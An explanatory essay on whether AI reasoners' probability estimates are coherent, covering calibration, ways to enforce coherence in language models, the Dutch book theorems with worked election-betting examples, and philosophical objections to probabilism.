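# Probabilistic coherence in AI reasoners: built into the structure or learned in training

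## What does it mean for an AI's probabilities to be coherent?

A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain is incoherent, whatever the weather turns out to be. The idea comes from the theory of subjective probability, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s to describe how a person's degrees of belief should fit together. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, especially to language models that are asked to estimate probabilities.

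### Events, worlds and credences

An *event* is anything that either happens or does not, such as rain in Oslo tomorrow or the failure of a bank before June. A *world* is one complete way of settling which of the events under discussion happen. Worlds exclude one another and cover every possibility, so exactly one is actual. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers coined the term for people. For an AI system, it means the number the system gives when asked for a probability, with no assumption about an inner state behind it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) stress in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense.

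For finitely many events, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three axioms of probability: the credence in each world is not negative, the credences in all the worlds sum to 1, and the credence in an event equals the sum of the credences in the worlds where it happens. The last of these, additivity, is the main constraint. The 0-to-1 range is less important. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats it as a convention for writing down strength of belief, like the choice between kilograms and pounds.

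Now take an election in which several candidates compete for one seat. Let A be a win for the first candidate and B a win for the second, so that A and B cannot both happen. A system gives A a credence of 0.5, B a credence of 0.3, and "A or B" a credence of 0.6. There are three worlds, and each one fixes the truth of all three claims (1 for true, 0 for false):

| World | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
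| First candidate wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second candidate wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone else wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Additivity requires a credence of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in "A or B". The system answered 0.6, so no distribution over the three worlds matches all three numbers, and a bettor who could trade at those numbers could guarantee a profit.

This can also be seen geometrically, which is useful once there are more than three questions. Each row of the table can be read as a point in space, and a distribution over the worlds gives a weighted average of those points. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.8). The set of all such averages is the *coherent set*, or in geometric terms the convex hull of the worlds. Here it is a flat triangle with a world at each corner, and the system's answers, (0.5, 0.3, 0.6), lie off it. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates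 from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) uses the same construction for any finite list of questions about one case.

Incoherence is a property of the three credences together, so the geometry can't be used to identify which one is wrong. Raising the credence in "A or B" to 0.8 restores coherence, but so does lowering the credence in A to 0.3, lowering the credence in B to 0.1, or shifting all three a little.

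Coherence also depends on which questions the system was asked. Without the question about "A or B", the credences 0.5 and 0.3 are coherent, because the remaining 0.2 can go to someone else winning. Adding questions can expose incoherence but never remove it. This is one reason to define coherence as agreement with *some* full distribution, rather than require the system to supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensibility version of the requirement. It allows a reasoner to have no credence in some claims, while the standard version requires one in every conjunction, disjunction and negation of the claims already considered. The weaker version is the practical one for AI systems, since a tester only ever has answers to finitely many questions.

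Some of the constraints are inequalities. If event A cannot happen without event B, A cannot be more probable than B. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.50 to A and 0.40 to B. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong, and anyone can see this long before either outcome is known.

### Accuracy and calibration

*Accuracy* is closeness to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. Suppose the first candidate wins the seat. The system's answers of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 then score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.16, an average of about 0.17. A rival system that was certain the second candidate would win would have answered 0, 1 and 1. Those answers are coherent, since they lie on a corner of the triangle, but their average score is about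 0.67, which makes them much less accurate than the incoherent system's answers.

Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent on any set of questions. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) extends the warning from beliefs to conduct. A model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice under uncertainty while its starting probabilities and its goals are both terrible. Coherence is still useful because a tester can check it without knowing any outcomes, even on questions that nobody can yet answer.

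An AI's credences are *calibrated* when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% come true. Calibration is a property of a long run of cases, whereas coherence can fail on a single case. It is easy to build a system that has one without the other.

Suppose a town gets rain on half of all days. A system that answers 0.9 to "Will it rain?" and 0.1 to "Will it stay dry?" every morning is always coherent but badly calibrated. Kato gives numbers for the opposite case, in which a system is calibrated but never coherent. This system foresees rain perfectly, answering 1 to "Will it rain?" before every wet day and 0 before every dry one, but it always answers 0.5 to "Will it stay dry?" Its answers to both questions are calibrated, because it rains after every 1 and never after a 0, and half of the days given 0.5 stay dry. But the two answers sum to 1.5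 before every wet day and to 0.5 before every dry one, while coherence requires them to sum to 1.

In that example the *average* answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which do sum to 1. Kato proves that if each question's answers are calibrated, the averages must be coherent, because they then equal real frequencies, which always add up. So a system that gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 in every election of the kind described above could not be calibrated on all three questions. Checking for incoherence can therefore sometimes show that a system isn't calibrated, but never that it is.

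Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. If it gets 62% of questions right and reports 0.62 for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish answers it knows from guesses. Its calibration also depends on which questions are included. On only the questions it gets wrong, its confidence is always too high by 0.62.

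### Language models and their separate answers

Most of the systems at issue are language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to everything else. To produce text, a program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, it predicts each next word in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely. Later stages train it to follow instructions and give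 answers that people prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems, and rewards for correct answers guide the adjustments.

A language model's probabilities for the next word sum to 1 in any given context, but this does not guarantee that its credences are coherent. A probability for the next word is not itself a credence about an election. To get that credence, someone has to ask the model a question and then either read off the probability of "yes" as the first word of the reply or have the model write out a number. This process, including the wording, format and context of the question, is called *elicitation*. Li, He and Li (2026) use both methods in *Beyond Calibration* and note that they can disagree. A question about A and a question about "A or B" are also different contexts, and no rule of arithmetic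 ties the model's output in one to its output in the other.

Models are usually served in a way that keeps these contexts apart. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes the interface as stateless: each request must include the whole conversation so far because the service does not otherwise keep it, although a beta feature now stores conversations for a short time. If one person asks about A, another about B and a third about "A or B" in separate sessions, the three computations therefore share only the network's parameters. Researchers who test for coherence deliberately copy this arrangement. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in its own session to mimic deployments in which questions come from different users, and Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, sends separate requests so that no answer is visible while the model produces another.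 A developer can put related questions into one request, but only after working out which questions are related. When questions are sent separately, nothing forces the answers to fit together, and measurements show that they often do not.

### Three places to enforce coherence

*Built-in enforcement* guarantees coherence through the system's structure. For example, a system could compute one credence per world, scale these to sum to 1, and get the probability of "A or B" by adding the credences of the worlds where it is true. No setting of its parameters could then produce the incoherent answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. A *correction step* changes the model's answers afterwards without changing the model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, for instance, moves the incoherent pair 0.40 and 0.50 to the nearest coherent pair, 0.45 and 0.45. *Learned enforcement* uses examples, losses or rewards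 during training to make coherent answers more likely. Andrews proposes a training penalty that is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

Engineers who need neural networks to respect physical limits divide their methods in much the same way. *DiffSlack* (2026) distinguishes penalties in training, filters that act after prediction, and constraints embedded in the network's architecture. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues for building the constraint in, because penalties offer no guarantee and corrections applied after training may reduce quality. This argument may not carry over to credences, because an engineer can usually write down a machine's limits in advance, while nobody can list the logical relations among all the questions a language model might be asked.

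The choice matters when software acts on the numbers. Suppose a program issues a warning whenever the credence in "A or B" exceeds 0.7. It gets 0.6 and issues no warning if it asks about "A or B" directly, but it gets 0.8 and issues one if it asks about A and B separately and adds the answers. Kato describes customer-service software with the same weakness. One rule sends a message to the billing department when the probability of a refund request is high enough, and another sends it to general support when the probability of any other request is high enough. If the answers are incoherent, both rules can fire, or neither. Li and colleagues imagine a fact-checking system that answers 0.7 when asked whether the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 when asked whether it fails to, so what happens to the claim depends on how a programmer phrased the question.

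Some proposals for safer AI rely more on coherence than this. Scientist AI, a design from the organisation LawZero, centres on a Predictor that estimates probabilities and does not pursue goals. As Potash explains, it can answer a question directly, or it can average its answers under the possible hidden explanations, weighting each by the explanation's probability. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 that a news source is careful, 0.9 that a report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that the report is true if the source is careless. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the direct answer were 0.7, the Predictor's answer would depend on how someone had split up the question, and a user who wanted a particular answer could try different splits until one produced it.

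The three methods would each protect such a system differently. A structure that guarantees coherence does so only for the events its designer wrote into it. A correction step can repair any group of answers once someone has collected them and stated how the events are related. Training might carry over to questions no one foresaw, but it gives no assurance about the particular question a decision depends on.

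## What do the Dutch book theorems prove?

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each fair by an agent's own credences, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Two theorems, one for each direction, prove that a bettor can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's credences are incoherent.

Frank Ramsey made the first of these claims almost in passing, in a 1926 essay. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, that person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". A cunning bettor could then make a book against that person and win whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti had the same idea independently. According to *The subjective theory*, de Finetti had written a complete account by April 1928 and published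 first, in 1930, while Ramsey's essay appeared only posthumously. The usual reference for the theorem is de Finetti's 1937 paper in French. The origin of the name "Dutch book" is unclear, though one of the mathematicians who worked on these theorems reported in 1955 that bookmakers used it.

### Credences as prices

The theorems depend on a link between belief and betting. The usual link is what *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls the betting interpretation. On this interpretation, having a credence of 0.5 in A means being willing to pay up to 0.5 for a ticket that is worth 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise, and to sell such a ticket for 0.5 or more. The prize on the ticket is the *stake*, and the price grows in proportion to it. The other party, the bettor, chooses the events, the stakes and which side of each bet to take.

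The bettor doesn't need to know anything about what will happen. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that even a bumbling or kindly bettor could sell the agent a losing book by accident. A bettor who knew who was going to win the election could also take the agent's money, but that would not be a Dutch book, because the same bets would have paid off for the agent if the election had gone differently.

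With credences as prices, de Finetti's theorem is that whenever an agent's credences in a finite list of events are incoherent, there is a Dutch book against them. The election example shows how one works. The agent's credences are 0.5 in A (the first candidate wins), 0.3 in B (the second candidate wins) and 0.6 in "A or B". The bettor sells the agent a ticket on A and a ticket on B, collecting 0.8, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from the agent for 0.6. The agent's gains and losses are then as follows:

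| World | Ticket on A, bought for 0.5 | Ticket on B, bought for 0.3 | Ticket on "A or B", sold for 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate wins | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Second candidate wins | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Someone else wins | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The bettor keeps 0.2 whoever wins. Each of the three tickets has a stake of 1, so this is about 0.067 per unit of total stake.

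The two tickets the agent bought together pay exactly what the ticket it sold pays, but it bought them for 0.8 and sold the other for 0.6. Its price for the same payoffs depends on whether they come on one ticket or two, which is what Ramsey meant about the form of the options. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, gives the example of a bookmaker taking bets on a race, who must value a single contract at two ounces of gold if it has the same combined payoff as two separate contracts he values at an ounce each.

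If the agent's credence in "A or B" had been too high, say 0.9, the bettor would have taken the other side of all three bets and made a sure profit of 0.1. A bettor can exploit other kinds of incoherence with fewer bets. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.9 in something certain will accept 0.9 for a ticket that is bound to pay out 1.

### Why the argument needs both directions

The first theorem alone gives no reason to prefer being coherent. For all it shows, everyone might be open to a Dutch book, coherent or not, and then coherence would offer no protection. Hájek calls this a "gaping loophole" in the argument as people often present it, and makes a comparison with mortality, where anyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but so will everyone who keeps it.

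The converse theorem says that if an agent's credences are coherent, no finite set of bets priced at those credences loses money in every world. John Kemeny proved this in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Sherman Lehman proved it independently at about the same time. Hájek thinks Ramsey was already aware of it, although no proof by Ramsey survives. Together, the Dutch book theorem and its converse show that credences are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar attribute this equivalence to de Finetti and use it as a test.

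To prove the converse, suppose the agent corrects its credence in "A or B" to 0.8. Its credences then come from a distribution that gives the three worlds probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under that distribution, every bet at the agent's own prices has an average gain of zero. The ticket on A, for instance, gains 0.5 with probability 0.5 and loses 0.5 with probability 0.5. Averages add, so any combination of such bets also has an average gain of zero. A combination that lost money in every world would have a negative average gain, so no such combination exists.

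Coherence protects an agent only against guaranteed losses. A coherent agent can still accept a bet that might lose and cannot win. For example, if its credence in some possible event is exactly 0, it will give away tickets on that event for nothing. Kemeny also considered Abner Shimony's stricter standard of fairness, which excludes such bets. Meeting that standard requires a further axiom, in effect that every possible event gets a credence above 0, which Kemeny described as highly controversial.

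### The geometric proof

De Finetti's proof of the theorem uses the geometry of the coherent set, and the blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains it with few prerequisites. The agent's credences are represented as a point c, here (0.5, 0.3, 0.6), and each world as a point w made of 0s and 1s. The agent's bets are a list of stakes S, positive for tickets bought and negative for tickets sold. The agent's net gain in world w is S·(w − c), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

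If c is incoherent, it lies outside the coherent set, and some point c\* of the set is nearest to it. The flat boundary through c\* at right angles to the line from c\* to c is a plane in three dimensions and a *hyperplane* in general. This hyperplane separates c from every world. If a world lay on c's side, the straight line from c\* to that world would pass through points closer to c than c\* is. The coherent set is convex, so it would contain that whole line, and c\* would not be the nearest point.

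The bettor can guarantee a profit against incoherent credences c by setting the agent's stakes to S = c − c\*, where c\* is the coherent point closest to c. If w lists the truth values in a given world, the agent's net gain there is S·(w − c). Every world lies either on the hyperplane through c\* perpendicular to S or on the far side of it from c, so the agent always loses at least the squared distance between c and c\*.

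In the election example, the nearest coherent point is (0.433, 0.233, 0.667), and the stakes are (0.067, 0.067, −0.067). The agent buys equal amounts on A and B and sells the same amount on "A or B", which is the original book at one-fifteenth of the size. All three worlds happen to lie on the boundary, which is why the agent lost exactly 0.2 in each with the original book.

The picture also proves the converse, that coherent credences can't be Dutch booked. If c lies in the coherent set, it is a weighted average of worlds, so for any stakes the weighted average of the agent's gains is zero, and they can't all be negative. The post states Shimony's stricter version of the converse, which also rules out books that lose in some worlds and break even in the rest. This version needs the extra axiom, and it fails for an agent with a credence of 0 in something possible.

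### How much a bettor can be sure of winning

Doubling every bet doubles the loss, so the size of a Dutch book means little until someone limits the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at 1 and ask for the most a bettor can be sure of winning. This is the *guaranteed profit*. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in event i, and let wᵢ be 1 if the event happens in world w and 0 if it does not. Let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on the event, positive when the bettor buys and negative when the bettor sells. The task is to find stakes that make t as large as possible subject to two conditions:

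- b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ≥ t in every world w
- |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly. It has one constraint for each world, so it becomes slow to solve when there are many events.

In the election example, the bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.067 by selling a third of a ticket on A, selling a third of a ticket on B and buying a third of a ticket on "A or B". Andrews and Sarkar rule out a more profitable set of bets by showing that the largest guaranteed profit equals a kind of distance, the smallest number d such that the agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than d.

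The argument treats the problem as a game. The bettor chooses stakes, and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the worlds to minimize the bettor's average profit. Letting the opponent mix worlds instead of picking the worst one makes no difference, because an average is never lower than its lowest component. The average profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the opponent's probabilities, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. So, by the minimax theorem, the result is the same whichever player commits first.

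Suppose, then, that the opponent commits first to a distribution that gives each event a probability qᵢ. The bettor's average profit is the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). With a total stake of 1, the bettor does best by putting it all on the event where qᵢ and pᵢ are furthest apart, which earns that gap. The opponent therefore picks the coherent assignment q whose largest gap from the agent's credences is as small as possible. This minimized gap is d, so the guaranteed profit is also d.

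In the example, the credences in A and B sum to 0.2 more than the credence in "A or B". Changing each of the three credences by at most d can close a gap of at most 3d, so d must be at least 0.2 / 3, or 0.067. Lowering A to 0.433, lowering B to 0.233 and raising "A or B" to 0.667 closes the gap with changes of that size. The bets guarantee the bettor 0.067, and because a coherent assignment lies that close, no book can guarantee more. This assignment is also the nearest by the ordinary straight-line distance in the geometric proof, although in other cases the nearest assignments under the two measures can differ.

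Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on the following day. The model's probability was 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The probability for the wide range is about 0.033 higher than the sum of the other two. If tickets are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, sell a third of a ticket on the wide one, and make 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

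Dividing by the total stake makes the same arithmetical error score lower when it is spread over more questions. The forecast of a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain is also out by 0.2, but it takes only two tickets to exploit, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked is 0.1 instead of 0.067.

### Bets over time

All the bets so far are placed at one moment. Other arguments concern how credences should change. *Conditionalization* is the rule that, after learning E, one's new credence in A should equal one's earlier credence in A conditional on E. This conditional credence is the credence in "A and E" divided by the credence in E. De Finetti interpreted it as the price of a bet on A that is called off and refunded if E does not happen.

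Suppose that a poll is due next week, and let E be the event that it puts the first candidate ahead. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in E. Its credence in A is 0.8 conditional on E and 0.2 conditional on E's failing, which fits its overall credence of 0.5 in A. If the poll puts the first candidate ahead, conditionalization would take it to 0.8. Suppose that it plans to move only to 0.6. David Lewis devised a betting strategy against such a plan, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973. Before the poll, the bettor sells the agent three tickets. If E happens, the bettor then buys the first ticket back at the agent's new price:

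| Ticket | Agent pays | Agent receives if E | Agent receives if not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if "A and E" | 0.4 | 0.6 (from resale) | 0 |
| 0.8 if not E | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 if E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent loses 0.1 either way, though each trade was fair by its credences at the time. The first two tickets together are a bet on A at a price of 0.8, with a refund if E does not happen. If E happens, the agent sells this bet back for 0.6 and so loses 0.2. The third ticket spreads that loss evenly over both cases. If the agent planned to overreact to the poll, the bettor would reverse the trades.

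Bas van Fraassen noticed that this strategy works only if the bettor knows about the planned 0.6 before the poll comes out, because the plan determines the third ticket and the direction of the trades. An agent that ends up at 0.6 without having planned to is not open to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument counts against adopting a rival rule in advance but doesn't show that an agent must have a rule at all. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that an agent that plans to conditionalize is safe from this kind of strategy.

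Another assumption is that the possible evidence forms a known *partition*. This means that the agent knows beforehand a list of the things it might learn, exactly one of which is true, and that it will learn that one and nothing more. A scheduled poll comes close to this. But if the agent hears the result from a friend who only passes on good news, it also learns that the friend chose to mention the poll, so conditionalizing on the result alone would be a mistake. An AI system that reads whatever documents a search turns up has no such list.

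Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to evidence that leaves the agent unsure. Suppose a blurred headline raises the agent's credence in E from 0.5 to 0.7. If its credence in A is 0.8 given E and 0.2 given not-E, Jeffrey's rule sets its new credence in A to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Brad Armendt constructed a similar betting strategy against anyone who plans to follow a conflicting rule.

Van Fraassen's *reflection principle* (1984) requires an agent's credence in A, conditional on its later having a credence of r in A, to be r. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* uses an equivalent version for an agent with a known partition of possible evidence. The agent must plan to be certain of whatever it learns, and its present credences must be a weighted average of the credences it plans to have. The geometric proof still works with the planned future credences in place of the worlds. If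 the present credences are not a weighted average of the planned ones, some list of stakes costs more now than it will later, whatever the agent learns, so the bettor can sell it to the agent now and buy it back later for less.

This leads to the *martingale property*, the condition that a reasoner's present credence equals the credence it expects to have on average in the future. (A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present one.) An agent that conditionalizes in the poll example expects to end up at 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages to its present credence of 0.5. The agent that plans to move to 0.6 or 0.2 violates the property, because it expects an average of 0.4 while its present credence is 0.5. Credences can still change under the property, but the agent must not expect them to rise or fall on average, since an agent that expects to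 become less confident already has grounds for being less confident.

The martingale property follows from reflection but is weaker. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.5 in A plans to toss a fair coin and move to 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails. Its expected future credence is 0.5, as the property requires. But the toss is no evidence about A, so the agent violates reflection, and Lewis's strategy works against it with "heads" as E. Foreseeable drift in an agent's credence therefore shows that its updating is faulty, but an agent without such drift may still update badly.

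Neither condition suits every reasoner. In William Talbott's example, a person ate spaghetti last night and is now 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten that evening, so she expects her credence then to be about 0.1. She shouldn't lower it today. A language model is in a similar position when early parts of a long conversation have dropped out of its context. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes that a Dutch book reveals incoherence only if the bets would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch books for the probability axioms meet this criterion and the one for reflection doesn't, while Mahtani leaves conditionalization open. The case for coherence at a single moment is therefore stronger than the case for any rule about how credences should change.

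### What the theorems take for granted

The proofs are beyond dispute, but they apply to an idealised agent. Whether real agents ought to resemble it is a separate question. The idealised agent has exact numerical credences and treats each one as both its highest buying price and its lowest selling price. Hájek notes that Dutch book arguments cannot establish this framework because they assume it. Suppose the agent in the election example bought only at 0.1 below its stated credences and sold only at 0.1 above them. The bettor would collect 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for the tickets on A and B but pay 0.7 for the one on "A or B", losing 0.1.

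The theorems also assume an agreed list of worlds, normally the one given by classical logic, in which every claim is either true or false. Brian Weatherson has given a Dutch book argument for a different set of axioms, based on intuitionistic logic, which does not guarantee that a claim or its negation holds. Even within classical logic, the list can include impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "nothing is both red and green all over". Propositional logic alone does not make this true, so an agent can satisfy axioms that require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, yet bet against this claim and be sure to lose.

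Stakes must also matter to the agent in proportion to their size, and amounts of money often don't. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who has £1.50 but needs £1.70 for the bus, and who otherwise faces a long walk in the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50 and pay back £1.70 if a fair coin lands heads. Accepting is reasonable, but if betting prices were credences, it would mean the person had a credence of at least 0.88 in heads.

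Finally, the value of a set of bets must be the sum of their separate values. Philosophers call this the *package principle*, and every Dutch book with more than one bet relies on it. It can fail for someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the fare home, since they might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. It can also fail when placing one bet affects the outcome of another. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but he knows that she hates him betting on politics. Betting on Labour would therefore make a bet on her mood worth less.

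The principle is even harder to maintain with infinitely many bets. Hájek retells a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve eat as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking on its own, but she loses the Garden if she takes them all.

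## Does a guaranteed loss show that a reasoner is irrational?

The Dutch book theorem is a result about prices and payoffs. *Probabilism*, the view that a rational agent's credences must be coherent, is a claim about how agents ought to be. Getting from one to the other takes further premises, which Hájek sets out roughly as follows:

1. An agent's credences are its betting prices.
2. If an agent's betting prices are incoherent, some set of bets at those prices loses money in every world.
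3. If such a set of bets exists, the agent is open to a guaranteed loss.
4. An agent that is open to a guaranteed loss is irrational.

The conclusion is that an agent with incoherent credences is irrational. Most defenders of probabilism want the stronger conclusion that the agent is *epistemically* irrational, meaning that the fault lies in its beliefs and not just in its handling of money. This is an ideal standard, suited to an agent that sees every logical consequence of what it believes. Nobody disputes premise 2, which is the theorem, but the other three premises all have critics.

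### Are credences betting prices?

A person who needs a bus fare may reasonably bet at prices that don't match their credences. A ticket on a claim that nobody could ever verify will never pay out, so its price doesn't measure how likely the buyer thinks the claim is. The price of a conditional bet can also differ from the matching credence, as Hájek illustrates with a case adapted from Colin Howson. You may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know, because it hides its surveillance well. Yet you should pay nearly full price for a bet that you will know, refunded if the CIA isn't spying, because once you find out that the bet is on, you will know that the CIA is spying on you.

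The usual fix for the bus fare problem is to measure the stakes in utility, which is how much the agent wants an outcome, instead of money. The standard way of defining utility relies on a *representation theorem*, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as maximizing expected utility with coherent credences. Anyone who accepts those conditions as requirements of rationality therefore already has an argument for probabilism, and the Dutch book adds little. The alternative is to loosen premise 1, so that credences usually correspond to betting prices but are not identical to them. The Dutch book theorem then constrains only the prices.

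An agent may also have different prices for buying and selling the same ticket. Hájek notes that an agent that never pays more than 0 for a ticket worth at most 1, and never sells one for less than 1, is safe from every Dutch book whatever it believes. Avoiding guaranteed loss therefore doesn't show that an agent's beliefs are coherent.

### Must the agent take all the bets?

According to Premise 3, the existence of a set of bets exposes the agent to loss. But the agent loses only if somebody offers the bets and the agent accepts them. Hájek compares this to visiting Venice. Anyone who goes there could die a painful death, but that is a reason to stay away only if it is likely enough. Similarly, an agent that rightly thinks there are no cunning bettors nearby has no practical reason to guard against them. The agent could also refuse to bet. Brian Hedden has argued that incoherence need not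 even make an agent exploitable.

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 to the package principle, which holds that a set of bets is worth the sum of their separate values. The agent in the election example has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "A or B". Suppose it has already bought tickets on A and B for 0.8 in total, and the bettor offers to buy a ticket on "A or B" from it for 0.6. Taken alone, this is a fair price by the agent's credences. But the agent can see that selling would lock in a loss of 0.2, and it can refuse without changing any credence. It just has to value the third bet differently because it already holds the first two.

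This objection is hard to dismiss because the package principle is so close to additivity, which the argument is supposed to establish. Additivity requires the credence in "A or B" to be the sum of the credences in A and B, and the package principle requires a pair of tickets, one on A and one on B, to be worth the sum of their values. Someone who doubts additivity therefore has no obvious reason to accept the package principle.

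One reply is to set aside cases where bets interfere with each other. This gives an argument for coherence in most ordinary cases, but not for probabilism, which forbids *all* incoherence. An agent might be incoherent only about events whose bets interfere, and then no Dutch book of the permitted kind would exist. The argument works when the stakes are small and the betting doesn't affect the events. The tickets on A and B together then pay exactly what the ticket on "A or B" pays in every world, so it is hard to see why an agent should want one more than the other.

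### Do guaranteed gains cancel guaranteed losses?

Another objection applies even if the agent takes every bet it considers fair. In *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005), Hájek points out that an incoherent agent can then also be offered bets that guarantee it a gain. If the agent above sells tickets on A and B for 0.5 and 0.3, and buys a ticket on "A or B" for 0.6, it makes 0.2 whoever wins. Every Dutch book can be reversed because the agent will take either side of a bet at its own price. On this objection, if a guaranteed loss counts against being incoherent, a guaranteed gain should count equally in favour.

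Hájek's repair replaces bets that are fair by the agent's credences with bets that are *fair or favourable*. This is reasonable, since an agent that accepts a ticket at a fair price should be even happier to get it for less. An incoherent agent can still lose in every world, because fair bets are still allowed. Each bet a coherent agent accepts has an average gain of zero or more under its own distribution, so the whole set can't lose in every world.

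Coherent agents can also make guaranteed gains. Suppose the agent corrects its credence in "A or B" to 0.8, and a careless seller offers that ticket for 0.7. The agent buys it, sells tickets on A and B for 0.5 and 0.3, and makes 0.1 in every world. Incoherence therefore isn't needed for a guaranteed gain, but it does add the risk of a guaranteed loss. I think this answers the symmetry objection, although it doesn't support the package principle.

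Premise 4 has other counterexamples. If Jack has a credence of 0.3 in rain and Jill has 0.4, a bettor can buy a ticket from Jack for 0.3, sell one to Jill for 0.4 and keep the difference, yet neither Jack nor Jill is irrational. Before chemists worked out the composition of water, it was also reasonable to doubt that water is H₂O. But on a common philosophical view, water could not have been anything else, so a bet that it wasn't H₂O was bound to lose.

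Accepting a sure loss can be rational. Losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Patrick Maher argues that accepting a sure loss is not irrational in itself, but choosing a *dominated* act is. An act is dominated if another available act does better in every world. By this standard, an agent that accepts a Dutch book it could have declined is irrational, because declining would have let it keep its money in every world, but an agent that has to choose among several losses can rationally take the least bad one.

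David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone with incoherent credences. Incoherence would be foolish in a country with such a force, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with incoherent beliefs *as beliefs*. Similarly, a guaranteed betting loss seems to give an agent a practical reason to avoid incoherence without showing that its beliefs are defective.

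### Bets as a sign of inconsistency

Ramsey had already read the argument differently, taking the loss only as a sign of a deeper fault, and Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt have defended this reading at length. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and changes the others. If there is a Dutch book at the agent's prices, the agent values the same thing differently depending on how it is described, and doing so is irrational. Armendt calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency". The agent in the election example has two prices for the same payoffs whether or not any bettor turns up, so the objection about Venice does not apply.

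Schick's objection still applies. An agent that rejects the package principle values one ticket at 0.5 and another at 0.3, but it has never valued the pair at 0.8, so it has not given the same thing two different values. Hájek adds that two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences. An agent that treats them differently may have failed to notice the equivalence. That falls short of the ideal of logical omniscience, but it is less clearly a contradiction.

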